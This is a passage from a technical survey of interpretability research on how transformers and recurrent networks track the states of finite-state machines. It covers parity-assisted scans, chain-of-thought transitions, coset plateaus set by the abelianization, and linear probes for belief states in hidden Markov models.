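The eight-symbol example shows why the prefix that must be restored doubles with each round of a scan. Before the first round, restoring position 1 is enough. After round 1, the last position will eventually use the product at position 2, so the first two positions must be restored. After round 2, the last position will use the product at position 4, so the first four must be restored. After round 3, the last position already holds the wrong answer, and restoring the earlier positions no longer helps.

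The trained networks fell into two groups, one matching the associative scan and the other the parity-assisted scan. Probing and patching gave the same classification for every network. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation or of a complete fixed-depth solution, even for S₃, where one exists. The parity-assisted networks learned something like the first half of the fixed-depth solution, computing the parity early and in parallel, but they relied on a scan for the rest.

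Patching distinguished the two mechanisms most clearly when Li and colleagues sorted the sequence pairs by parity. When the clean and corrupted sequences led to final states of the same parity, both kinds of network showed the doubling pattern. When the parities differed, the associative networks still showed it, but in the parity-assisted networks, restoring a prefix after the early layers recovered part of the information about the clean state and the predicted state had the wrong parity. This places the parity calculation at around layers 3 to 5. Setting activations to zero gave similar evidence for the scan. In early layers, losing any one position was very damaging, while in later layers the important positions were increasingly far apart.

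Probing gave consistent results. In both types of network, the share of states that probes could read grew roughly exponentially with depth. Probes could read the parity in early to middle layers of the parity-assisted networks, but only at the final layer, or not at all, in the associative ones. At about the second layer of parity-assisted networks trained on S₃, a state probe assigned the correct state a probability of about one third. This is expected if the activations reveal only the parity, because three of the six states have each parity. A network can also stop at narrowing the state to a class of possibilities, but here that is an intermediate stage.

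Near the output, the S₃ states of the parity-assisted networks formed a triangular prism. One direction separated even from odd states, and the other two separated the states into three pairs of one even and one odd state. The pairings varied between networks, so two networks with the same general mechanism can organise their states differently.

Attention patterns provided further evidence. The parity-assisted networks had "parity heads" in early layers, which attended mainly to odd permutations, the symbols one has to count to find the parity. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. The highest score on S₃ was 90.1% in a parity-assisted network and 3.3% in an associative one, and on S₅ the highest scores were 83.6% and 5.9%. In associative networks, the strongest attention links formed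 a tree that reached further back at each layer, though with redundant and crossing branches.

Associative networks were generally more accurate on longer sequences than parity-assisted networks, and they reached a lower training loss sooner. Both kinds of network were nearly perfect up to a length close to that of the training data, after which accuracy fell steeply. In associative networks, accuracy on parity and on the full state dropped below 98% at the same length. In parity-assisted networks, accuracy on parity fell at a longer length than accuracy on the state.

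#### What decides which mechanism a network learns

The difference appears early in training. Parity-assisted networks first learn the parity for all 100 positions and learn the states only later, while associative networks improve on both at the same time. Changing only the order of the training data could switch a network from one mechanism to the other.

Which algorithm a model learned depended more on its architecture and initial weights than on its size. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative scan and the parity-assisted scan, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative scan if they had been pretrained and the parity-assisted scan if they started from random weights. Li and colleagues list several differences between the two architectures, including how they encode positions, but do not establish which difference is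 responsible.

A preliminary task could also influence which scan a network learned. Networks that first learned to predict the state's parity went on to learn the parity-assisted scan, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have tended to learn the associative one. Networks that first learned to predict symbols from documents with a simple topic structure always learned the associative scan. Predicting uniformly random symbols first had no effect, so the extra training alone was not responsible. Gradually lengthening the sequences did not determine the choice either, since two of five GPT-2 runs learned the associative scan and three learned the parity-assisted one.

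Li and colleagues stress that the signatures are necessary conditions for each algorithm, not sufficient ones. A network may match the pattern of a scan and still differ in its details, particularly in how the parity-assisted networks combine what remains after the parity. Some successful networks do not store products at all. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) examines models that read two operations, r and s, and finds running counts of each in the activations that enter the last block, with r counted separately at odd and even positions. Interventions changed the output in the way those counts predict, not in the way products of prefixes would predict.

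### When the model writes down its states

The problem of depth changes if a model can use chain of thought, writing intermediate states as text before it answers. The model then needs only one transition to compute each new state from the state it has just written and the next input symbol. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines how a transformer computes that transition.

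The experiments used three groups with 60 elements each: A₅, addition modulo 60, and the solvable group A₄ × Z₅. A sequence counted as correct only if every state was right. GPT-2-like transformers that wrote out their states solved all three groups at every length tested, while the same kind of transformer without written states failed on longer sequences. Several variants also failed on them, including one that reuses its layers and one that can emit "pause" tokens before it answers.

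The models also passed a test designed to detect solutions that depend on the input symbols alone. Zhang and colleagues divided each group's elements into classes and drew every training sequence from a single class, then tested on sequences that mixed classes. Every class generates the whole group, so the training data still covered all the states. Accuracy stayed perfect, which suggests that the models used the written states instead of a pattern in the inputs.

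#### The neurons that carry out a transition

Suppose the model has received the symbols m₁ to m₁₀ and has written q₁ to q₄. It must combine q₄ with m₅ to get q₅. Zhang and colleagues patched one attention head or MLP block at a time, replacing its activations with those from a prompt that leads to a different state. On A₅, the important components were the first MLP at the position of the input symbol (m₅ here) and the last few MLPs at the position of the latest written state (q₄). The first MLP prepares the symbol, attention carries it to the position of the latest state, and the late MLPs produce the new state.

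Replacing individual attention heads had little effect, but the model still needs attention to find the right symbol. Blocking attention from the latest written state to m₅ reduced the accuracy of a probe for that symbol from above 0.9 to nearly zero. Several heads may carry the same information, which would explain why replacing one of them had little effect.

The final MLP, MLP11, accounted for 72% of the increase in the new state's output score, so Zhang and colleagues examined its neurons. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of an input symbol and a previous state, and exactly 60 of them lead to each new state. For each neuron, they selected the 60 combinations in which it contributed most to the correct state. They compared these with the 60 combinations that lead to each state, and assigned the neuron to a state if the F1 score was at least 0.2. Since both sets have 60 members, this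 means they shared at least 12 combinations, whereas a random set of 60 would share 1 on average.

They could assign 90.0% of the neurons in MLP11 to a state by this criterion, compared with 79.6% in the MLP before it and 38.7% in the one before that. In MLP11, 15.5% of the neurons matched a state perfectly. These figures call for some caution because the researchers used the correct transition table to calculate each neuron's contribution. A neuron that strongly promotes one state in the output can therefore score well even if its own activity is not very selective.

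Two further scores compare the active neurons directly. The overlap between two prompts that activate the sets of neurons N and N′ is |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|. If each prompt activates ten neurons and they share nine, the overlap is 9/11, or about 0.82.

- **Compression** is this overlap for two prompts that lead to the same state. It is 1 if both activate exactly the same neurons.
- **Distinction** is 1 minus the overlap for two prompts that lead to different states. It is 1 if they have no active neurons in common.

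On A₅, both scores averaged close to 1 at every step. Zhang and colleagues found similar results for the other two groups and for a larger GPT-2 model, and concluded that the transformer had recovered the finite state machine.

For single transitions, the scores support the claim that different combinations of symbol and previous state activate nearly the same neurons when they lead to the same next state. The scores are less informative about hidden memory, because the text already contains the previous state and the model has to output the new one immediately after MLP11.

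Zhang and colleagues also infer that the model uses partly different neurons for the same state at different steps. About 80% of the most active neurons in MLP11 belonged to the correct state, but these were only about 25% of all the neurons assigned to it. An analyst who pooled activations from all positions might therefore find several groups of neurons for a single state of the machine.

#### Missing, wrong and additional steps

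The model depends on the last written state, so although errors in earlier states hardly affected its next prediction, an error in the last one reduced accuracy to 0.017. Training on sequences with such errors raised accuracy to 0.896. The retrained model had learned to recover the true previous state from the activations one position earlier. When the researchers blocked attention to that position in the last layer, a probe could no longer find the correct new state.

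Zhang and colleagues also trained models on sequences that randomly omitted some of the written states. In these models, probes at the last position detected the next three states, each in deeper layers than the one before. Suppressing the first of these states almost eliminated the second. The models therefore seem to compute a few transitions one after another within their layers. Li and colleagues did not find this step-by-step method over 100 symbols, but a network has enough layers to use it for two or three transitions.

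Writing down the states did not make the models work at every length. After training on sequences of up to 20 symbols, a model without explicit position vectors had the following accuracy:

| Length | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written states | 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.868 | 0.527 | 0.24 | 0.088 | 0 |
| LSTM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single transition is the same at any sequence length, but the model also has to find the matching input symbol, and that search may become unreliable in longer sequences. Zhang and colleagues found that the wrong neurons activated at steps beyond the training length, but did not identify the cause. Liu and colleagues trained some models that avoided this failure, and those models gave more weight to recent positions.

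### Absorbing written steps into the layers

A model can also learn with written steps and then learn to do without them. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, first trained transformers to write every intermediate state, then gradually removed them from the training sequences, starting with the earliest. By the end, the model had to give the final state immediately after the input. They tried this on counters modulo various numbers and on S₃, with strings of 15, 20 and 25 symbols.

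Four-layer transformers failed when they had to learn the final state directly, but often succeeded when written steps were gradually removed during training. The failure doesn't contradict the earlier successes of Liu and colleagues or of Li and colleagues, because their networks were given the correct state at every position as labels, while these were given only the final state. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) similarly reports that transformers tracking shuffled variables in Python sessions solved the task only when the training data frequently revealed the state.

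A model that no longer writes out its steps does not necessarily need a layer for each one. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this with a counter modulo 7 over 25 steps, comparing networks with 4, 10 and 25 layers. All had about the same total number of parameters, so the shallower networks were wider. Greater width helped more than greater depth, and the 25-layer networks did poorly even though they had a layer for every transition. In other experiments, a single layer could be enough.

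This favours a parallel shortcut over a sequence of states computed layer by layer. The evidence is indirect because it comes from success rates, not activations, and deep networks may be harder to train this way. But it does show that a network does not need one layer for each step it no longer writes out. An analyst who looked for the written states in successive layers might find none, even though the model first learned the task by writing them out.

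Models that had absorbed the computation also generalized less well. When the input numbers had totals outside the usual range, models that wrote all their steps did almost as well as on familiar data, but accuracy fell as training removed more of the written states. More layers helped with these inputs for parity, but deeper networks still lost accuracy on them for counters modulo 3 and 5.

Networks had particular trouble with counters modulo a prime number, succeeding less often with 11 and 13 than with 14, 15 and 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this is because, by the Chinese remainder theorem, a network can count modulo 15 by counting separately modulo 3 and modulo 5, which takes less MLP width than handling all 15 values together. They prove that a transformer with logarithmic depth can use this method with an MLP width proportional to the sum of the prime-power factors, here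 3 + 5 = 8. But 16 is itself a prime power and can't be split this way, so the theorem cannot explain why 16 was easier than 13.

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that gradually removing the written steps works in one simplified case, parity over an unknown subset of the input bits. A one-layer transformer first learns to write the partial parities, then learns to give the answer directly, and ends up correct on every possible input. The transformer in the proof has a fixed MLP that already computes whether any sum is odd or even. The networks in their experiments had to learn that function from examples, and the researchers consider this the main reason those networks failed on unusual inputs.

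## When the model knows only a class of possible states

A network with a parity-assisted scan first determines whether the state is even or odd, then which state it is. Other networks complete only the first step at most positions in a sequence. They track a smaller machine than the one that produced the data, so their activations may not represent every original state an analyst looks for. Zhiyu Zhang and Yupeng Li examine such networks in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, a preprint from September 2026.

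### Two smaller machines for three objects

The machine discussed earlier has six states, one for each order of the objects A, B and C. A network can track either of two facts about the order without tracking the full order.

| State | Parity | Place of C |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | even | last |
| BCA | even | middle |
| CAB | even | first |
| BAC | odd | last |
| ACB | odd | middle |
| CBA | odd | first |

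The next parity depends only on the current parity and the next symbol, so a network that tracks only parity behaves like a machine with two states. Three orders share each parity, so the network picks the right one a third of the time, compared with a sixth for random guessing. The next place of C also depends only on its current place and the next symbol. A network that tracks only C behaves like a machine with three states. Two orders share each place of C, so this network picks the right one half the time.

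Both divisions come from subgroups. A subgroup is a set of rearrangements that includes "do nothing", the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in sequence. The three even rearrangements form one subgroup, and ABC and BAC form another. For a subgroup H and a state q, the right coset Hq contains the states that result from applying a member of H first and then q. If H is {ABC, BAC} and q is ACB, the coset is {ACB, BCA}, the two orders with C in the middle. The right cosets of a subgroup are all the same size, and each state belongs to exactly one of them.

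When a sequence is split into segments, the parities of the segments determine the parity of the whole. Two odd segments, for example, always make an even one. The same isn't true of the place of C. Suppose one segment moves C to the first place, and the next belongs to the class {ABC, BAC}, so it either does nothing or swaps the first two places. C then ends up first in one case and in the middle in the other. A subgroup whose cosets combine consistently is called normal, and its cosets form a smaller group, the quotient. A scan that combines segments could therefore work with parity alone, but not with the place of C alone. A network that updates its state after every symbol could use either.

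The abelianization is the most detailed quotient in which the order of the symbols doesn't matter. For rearrangements of three objects, BAC followed by ACB gives BCA, while the reverse order gives CAB. The commutator xyx⁻¹y⁻¹ measures the difference between xy and yx. The commutators generate the commutator subgroup [G, G], whose cosets are the classes of the abelianization. In this example, [G, G] consists of the three even rearrangements, so the abelianization is parity and each class has size f = 3.

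### Exact accuracy and class size

Zhang and Li trained four-layer transformers with about 3.2 million parameters to output the state after each of 100 symbols. Every element of the group could appear as a symbol, with equal probability. The networks tracked the exact state for the first few symbols. Accuracy then fell to a plateau whose height depended on the group, and which matched what one would expect if the network found the class in the abelianization and guessed among its members:

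exact accuracy ≈ class accuracy / f

The rule has no adjustable parameters. The table compares it with results at positions 17 to 100, given as ranges over two or three training runs.

| Group | States | Class size f | 1/f | Exact accuracy when the class is right | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₄, symmetries of a square | 8 | 2 | 50% | 49.95–50.05% | 99.94–99.99% |
| S₃, orders of three objects | 6 | 3 | 33.33% | 33.32–33.39% | 99.89–99.92% |
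| A₄, even rearrangements of four objects | 12 | 4 | 25% | 25.00–25.02% | 99.97% |
| SL(2,3), a group of matrices | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.45–12.49% | 99.95–99.98% |
| S₄, orders of four objects | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% | 99.77–99.98% |
| S₅, orders of five objects | 120 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% | 79.36–99.99% |

SL(2,3) has the same number of states as S₄ and the same number of classes as A₄ (three), but its plateau differs from both. Class size correctly predicts the plateau for all three groups.

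Four objects can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each even rearrangement in A₄ either rotates these three pairings or leaves them all in place. The class records only that rotation, if any. One A₄ network identified the correct class 99.96% of the time and the exact state 24.98% of the time. It could also have scored about 25% by confidently choosing a single, varying member of the class each time, so Zhang and Li measured how it distributed probability within the correct class. The average KL divergence from a uniform distribution was 0.000232 bits, compared with 2 bits for a confident choice of one member. Only 0.05% of the probability fell outside the class.

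Results for the final activations were similar. In the A₄ networks, linear probes recovered the class more than 99.9% of the time but identified the state within it 24.85% of the time, about chance level. This doesn't rule out a nonlinear encoding. In a D₄ network, for example, a linear probe could read two binary quantities but not their product. Still, a method that merges the four states in a class into one discrete code may describe such a network correctly.

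For comparison, the same architecture reached 99.26% exact accuracy on C₈, addition modulo 8, so tracking eight states over 100 symbols was not too difficult in itself. Order never matters in addition, so each class in C₈ contains a single state. In A₅, all 60 states belong to one class, and the networks scored about 1/60, which is chance. The S₅ networks also scored about 1/60, which is twice the chance rate of 1/120, because they tracked the parity and that narrows the 120 states to 60.

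#### Longer training

More training didn't necessarily remove the plateau. One S₄ network trained for five million updates, or 1.28 billion sequences, and by the end tracked the exact state for only nine symbols. From position 17 onwards, it had the right parity 99.67% of the time. In those cases it gave the exact state 8.28% of the time, close to the 1/12 expected from guessing among the 12 states with that parity. S₄ also has a finer quotient with six classes, based on how a permutation rearranges the three ways of splitting four items into pairs. Accuracy on those classes never exceeded 34.1%, and knowing only the parity would give 33.3%.

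A D₄ network trained for just as long did extend its exact tracking to 37 symbols after about three million updates, but this had fallen back to 21 by the end of training. Its class accuracy also dropped to 67.62% at one point before recovering.

The networks stay on the plateau even though every training label gives the exact state. Zhang and Li constructed inputs that lead to each state in the same class, then measured the part of the gradient that distinguishes those states. Individual examples still gave a signal at position 40, but the signals largely cancelled. In nine networks, their combined strength was 0.8% to 3.3% of the sum of their individual strengths. Changing the gradients artificially did not extend exact tracking, so it remains unclear whether this cancellation keeps the networks on the plateau.

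### What the symbols reveal without their order

A model is order-blind if its output depends only on how often each symbol has occurred. Zhang and Li prove that, for sequences of three or more symbols, such a model can always determine the class in the abelianization but nothing finer.

It can determine the class because order doesn't matter in the abelianization. For the other direction, suppose it can compute some property of the final state. The property must be the same for the sequences x, y, z and x, z, y, which contain the same symbols. Their products differ by a commutator:

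xyz = (xzy)(y⁻¹z⁻¹yz)

Since x can be any element, xzy can be any state. Multiplying a state by a commutator therefore never changes the property, so the property has the same value throughout each class.

The argument requires a free first symbol, so it doesn't apply to sequences of length two. With three objects, two identical swaps cancel, and two different swaps produce a rotation. The symbols alone therefore distinguish ABC from the other even states at this length, but they don't distinguish BCA from CAB.

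The theorem concerns properties that the model gets right on every sequence. On particular sequences, symbol counts can still make some members of a class more likely than others. For instance, if every symbol so far was "do nothing", the state is certain. This advantage fades as sequences get longer. For three objects with all six symbols equally likely, the best possible accuracy without using order is about 63% after three symbols, 38% after eight and 33.5% after 17. Zhang and Li prove that this best accuracy tends to 1/f for every finite group under uniform inputs. So 1/f is also the long-run limit for any model that ignores order, however it divides its probability among the members.

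The transformers nearly ignored the order of the symbols. In 28 networks covering seven groups, Zhang and Li shuffled the symbols before each position and compared the output distributions. Beyond the stretch that the networks tracked exactly, the distributions differed on average by 0.0012 to 0.0163 bits of Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 1 bit. This makes the match with 1/f less surprising, though it does not show that the networks ignored order completely. *Relational Composition as Parallel Transport* (2026) derives a limit of the same form for readouts that use limited information about order, under an assumption about how evenly the states are spread.

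He, Fan and colleagues (2026) independently found the same plateau in *Ceiling of a Task*. At length 128, their four-layer transformers, which wrote no intermediate steps, solved addition modulo 60 but scored 1/4 on A₄ × Z₅, whose classes have four members. Training did not find the fixed-depth solution that exists for this group. On A₅, with the correct state as a label at every position, transformers tracked the state exactly for about 8 symbols with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

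### Transformers that retain some of the order

Some transformers learn more than the abelianization. Zhang and Li trained a three-layer network on S₄ using only odd rearrangements as symbols, and it learned the six classes based on the three pairings. These classes behave like the orders of three objects, so the sequence of the symbols matters. The network identified the class almost perfectly up to position 20, but its accuracy fell to 72% at position 100. Each class has four members, and when the class was right, the exact state was right 25.01% of the time. The class-size rule therefore also holds for finer quotients, with their class size in place of f. Only five of 21 runs on seven groups with restricted inputs showed an intermediate quotient.

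Restricting the symbols can also make exact tracking possible. Zhang and Li repeated Liu and colleagues' method on D₄ with two symbols, a quarter-turn and a reflection, and accuracy was at least 99.9%. With these symbols, the state is determined by whether each of three counts is odd or even: the number of turns, the number of reflections, and the number of turns at even positions. A turn followed by a reflection gives a different state from a reflection followed by a turn, and the third count differs between them because the turn is at position 1 in the first sequence and position 2 in the second.

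This method of counting fails if "do nothing" is added as a third symbol, because the network can then no longer recover the state by weighting each symbol by its position. In three runs with that symbol, the networks tracked the state for only 23 to 26 positions and then guessed between two candidates. Adding a symbol that leaves the state unchanged can therefore affect which machine the network learns.

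Li and colleagues' results on S₃ and S₅ show that larger networks can get past the plateau even with unrestricted inputs. Zhang and Li trained three networks from scratch on S₃ with that method, and one went through a phase in which its predictions identified only the parity. Within the correct parity, its predictions had an entropy of about 1.58 bits, almost exactly that of a uniform choice among three states.

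### Recurrent networks track individual objects

Recurrent networks update their state after every symbol, so they aren't limited to classes that also work for segments. Zhang and Li trained LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a similar design) with about as many parameters as the transformers. Before one LSTM on S₅ tracked the state exactly, its accuracy plateaued near 1/24, 1/6 and 1/2, the values expected from knowing the places of one, two and three of the five objects. It never went through a stage at which it knew only the parity.

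A₅ gives the clearest contrast because it has no quotient between the full group and a single class. The transformers stayed at chance. At learning rates that worked, all three LSTMs and all three GRUs went through a stage in which they tracked the positions of only two of the five objects. Those positions are consistent with three even permutations, so accuracy was about 1/3. All six models then tracked the state almost exactly, although one LSTM later lost this ability. At a higher learning rate, the GRUs failed without going through the two-object stage.

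The errors confirmed this interpretation. If a network represents the positions of two objects, its wrong answers should still place those two correctly. On average, about 97% of the errors at these stages met this condition. Comparing each wrong answer with the true state in the reverse order, which would correspond to left cosets, reduced the share to about 10%, as expected for a subgroup that isn't normal.

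The transformers showed no such stages. Five S₅ networks, checked at 7,430 points during training, never tracked a non-normal coset, and all ended up tracking only the parity. Zhang and Li do not claim that the architecture rules out such stages. When they fed the final activations at each position back into the network at the next position, one transformer on S₄ went through a non-normal stage. The stage appeared again when they restarted training from the same random seed, but not with two other seeds.

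### A current answer or a state carried forward

The recurrent networks on A₅ had 20 classes, one for each possible pair of places. Zhang and Li averaged the activations in each class and looked for directions that separated these averages. In four of the six networks, three directions were enough, and the 20 averages lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron. Each input symbol corresponded to a rotation of this shape. A dodecahedron fits because its rotations form the group A₅, and three of the 60 rotations leave any given corner in place, which gives 60/3 = 20 corners. Individual activations moved less regularly than the averages.

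To test whether the network used these directions as its memory, the researchers took two sequences that were in different classes at position 50. They copied only the components along these directions from one sequence (the donor) into the other (the recipient), then continued with the recipient's remaining symbols. If the directions store the class, later predictions should match the donor's class as updated by those symbols. Over the next 50 positions, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions did. When the researchers copied everything except these directions, the recipient's class stayed in place 89.1% to 99.9% of the time. The two LSTMs that used seven directions gave similar results, but only when the researchers copied all seven.

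Transformers also arrange their class averages in simple shapes. The three classes of A₄ form a triangle, and the eight states of C₈ form an approximate octagon. Of 40 networks trained across 11 groups, 38 used the fewest dimensions that could represent the quotient this way. Zhang and Li copied the components in these dimensions from a donor sequence to another sequence at position 51, after the last layer. In the 39 networks with accurate class predictions, the output switched to the donor's class in 93% to 100% of cases. Copying the whole 256-dimensional vector at that point would guarantee a switch, but a few dimensions were enough. Copying all the other dimensions instead produced the donor's class less than 1% of the time.

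Copying at the output can't affect later positions, so a second experiment replaced the whole activation at position 51 one layer earlier, where attention could still pass it on. If the network carries parity forward from that position, replacing an odd recipient's activation with an even donor's should flip every later parity prediction. The predictions almost never flipped. The median share that followed the donor was 0.9% at the next position and 0.05% twenty positions later. The median share that stayed with the recipient's original class was 96.8% and 99.8% at the same two positions.

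One would expect this if the transformer computes the class anew at each position from the earlier symbols. The class directions would then encode the current class but not serve as memory for the next step. However, in some networks the replacement didn't reliably change even the current prediction; success rates ranged from 28.6% to 100%. A network might also spread its memory over several positions, in which case replacing one would not be enough.

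### How to detect a smaller machine

The first clue is a plateau in accuracy. An analyst can plot accuracy by position, skip the initial stretch where the network tracks the exact state, and compare the plateau with the reciprocals of possible class sizes. Skipping too few positions inflates the average. On three D₄ networks, accuracy on the exact state, among predictions with the right class, was 52.5% to 54.9% when averaged from position 9, because the networks were still tracking the exact state at some of those positions. Averaged from position 17, it was 50.0% to 50.7%, close to the predicted 50%. Even a close match doesn't identify the classes. At a plateau of 1/3, the S₃ transformers were tracking parity, while the A₅ recurrent networks were tracking the places of two objects.

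To find the classes without choosing them in advance, Zhang and Li averaged the network's output distributions over all the histories that led to each true state. They clustered states whose averages differed by less than 0.15 in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and checked whether the clusters were cosets. In 41 transformers on nine groups, this recovered the abelianization 38 times and separated all the states in the other three. The same idea should work for machines that aren't groups. If each symbol sends all the states in one cluster to a single cluster, the clusters form a smaller machine.

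Averages can hide inconsistent predictions, so individual predictions need checking as well. Some of the larger S₃ networks were confidently wrong late in the sequence and assigned only half their probability to the correct parity. They too had stopped tracking the exact state, but they were not tracking parity instead.

The analyst can then shuffle the earlier symbols to test whether the classes depend on order. In three networks that had learned order-sensitive quotients, shuffling changed the predictions about those classes by 0.24 to 0.54 bits, but changed the predictions about the abelianization by at most 0.02 bits. Shuffling should also change the output early in the sequence, where the network still tracks the exact state. If it doesn't, a small effect later in the sequence is very weak evidence that the classes don't depend on order.

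## Finding states in ordinary activations with probes and clusters

In the group tasks, the symbols determine the machine state, so a perfect observer always knows it. In a hidden Markov model, even a perfect observer can usually only assign a probability to each machine state, and this distribution is called a belief state. Researchers have used linear probes to look for belief states in trained networks, and have clustered activations to look for discrete states. Neither approach changes the network, whereas other methods force it to use discrete codes during training.

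### Updating a belief

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and the symbols A, B and C. At each step, the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's most likely symbol (A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

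Suppose an observer who knows these numbers sees A and then B.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before any symbol | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Allowing for a transition | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the chance of emitting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Belief after A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The machine may have changed state before it emitted the B, so the observer first allows for a transition. The probability of state 1 becomes 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 ≈ 0.773. The observer then multiplies each state's probability by that state's chance of emitting B, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the second symbol had been another A, the belief in state 1 would have risen to 0.975.

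Both steps fit into one formula. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i moves to state j and emits x. If the current belief is the row vector η, the belief after seeing x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to x before seeing it.

A belief over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each symbol maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy of itself, pulled towards one of the corners. The next symbol does the same to those copies, and so on. The three machine states therefore produce infinitely many belief states, which form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

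### The belief triangle in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in Mess3 sequences. It could read at most ten symbols, so they were able to run it on every possible input and calculate the correct belief for each one. They then used linear regression to fit

b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is the final-layer activation, a vector of 64 numbers, and b is the correct belief. The fitted map projects the activations onto a plane. There they reproduced the fractal closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

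A regression on 64 numbers might be able to produce almost any shape. To test this, Shai and colleagues kept the fractal but randomly reassigned its points to the inputs. The regression no longer produced a useful map and sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, the error was similar to that of the full fit. They also applied the method to checkpoints from earlier in training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the map's error fell as the network's predictions improved, so the architecture alone did not produce the detailed pattern.

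### Does good prediction already imply the result?

Shai first described the experiment in a blog post, also titled *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, and readers disagreed about how much the experiment showed. One suspected that the fractal came mostly from the plotting method, but withdrew the objection after Shai confirmed that a linear projection of the activations produces the fractal directly.

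A more lasting objection was that the result was inevitable. A network needs the probabilities of the hidden states to predict well, and the critic argued that this follows from the good regulator theorem, roughly the theorem that a good controller of a system must model that system. Shai replied that the belief states describe how an observer makes inferences about the machine, which is a richer structure than either the machine's three states or the next-symbol probabilities that the network learns to output. Another participant pointed out that the theorem doesn't specify how a network should encode the beliefs, so it was still informative that a linear probe could read them. The critic agreed that this part was new, though not necessarily surprising.

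The critic is right about the fractal, because its shape follows from Bayes' rule once the beliefs are linearly encoded. But the linear encoding is an empirical finding. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts another process, RRXOR, perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

For Mess3, however, the training task may explain much of even the linear encoding. Another reader noted that the next-symbol probabilities are an invertible linear function of the belief. With the settings above, the probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state 1. A network that outputs the right probabilities must therefore have enough information in its final layer to determine the belief. This doesn't quite guarantee that a linear probe will recover the belief, because the output layer computes scores that correspond to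 the logarithms of the probabilities. Still, it is hard to use Mess3 to show that a network represents anything beyond its next prediction.

RRXOR is a better test because many of its 36 belief states share a next-symbol prediction. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer knows that a new group of three has just begun. After the first bit, the correct prediction for the second is 50/50, whether the first was 0 or 1. But the observer still has to remember the first bit, because the third depends on it.

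Shai and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of belief states in the network's representation. The distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these distances, while the distances between the correct next-symbol predictions explained 31%. The network had therefore retained distinctions unnecessary for predicting the next symbol. However, a linear map could find them only in the combined activations of all the layers. They point out that the final layer can discard whatever doesn't affect the next symbol. This explains why the final layer wasn't enough on its own, but not why the earlier layers weren't. The information seems to be spread out across those layers.

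Their theoretical argument is also weaker for transformers than for recurrent networks. A recurrent network must store everything it will need later in its current state, whereas a transformer can use the earlier symbols at every position and so could calculate each prediction without forming a complete belief. Shai and colleagues acknowledge this and present their claim about transformers as a hypothesis that the experiments support. They did not test whether the network updates one belief to get the next, or whether changing an encoded belief would change the prediction.

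### Attention adds up separate corrections

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a one-layer transformer arrives at these beliefs. Bayes' rule is recursive, since each new belief depends on the previous one. An attention head instead adds up contributions from all earlier positions at once, and each contribution can depend only on the symbol at that position. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore asked what the belief would look like if each symbol contributed its own independent correction:

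approximate belief = π + Σₛ [P(S | zₛ) − π]

Here π is an observer's belief before seeing any symbols, S is the current machine state, and P(S | zₛ) is the observer's belief after seeing only the symbol at position s.

The main example uses different settings for Mess3. The machine stays in its state with probability 0.7, moves to each of the others with probability 0.15, and emits the favoured symbol with probability 0.6. Seeing an A now raises the probability of state 1 from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. If the A came one step earlier, the correction shrinks to 0.55 times that amount, because the machine may have changed state since. Each further step shrinks it by the same factor. In general, the factor is 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state.

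For the sequence A, B, the separate corrections add up to a belief of (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), which is close to the exact (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The sum is less accurate when the symbols repeat the same evidence, because each correction is calculated as if its symbol were the only one. After a long run of A's, the sum gives state 1 a probability of 0.926, while the exact belief levels off at 0.818.

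The trained network followed this approximation closely. Its attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and fell by the predicted factor at each step. The vectors that attention added to the residual stream formed three clusters, one per symbol, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed visibly from the correct belief fractal but resembled the one predicted by the sum. The MLP, working on each position separately, then transformed this fractal into nearly the correct one.

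The match was good when the favoured symbol had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually worsened outside that range. Piotrowski and colleagues don't have a comparable theory of the MLP, which makes the final correction.

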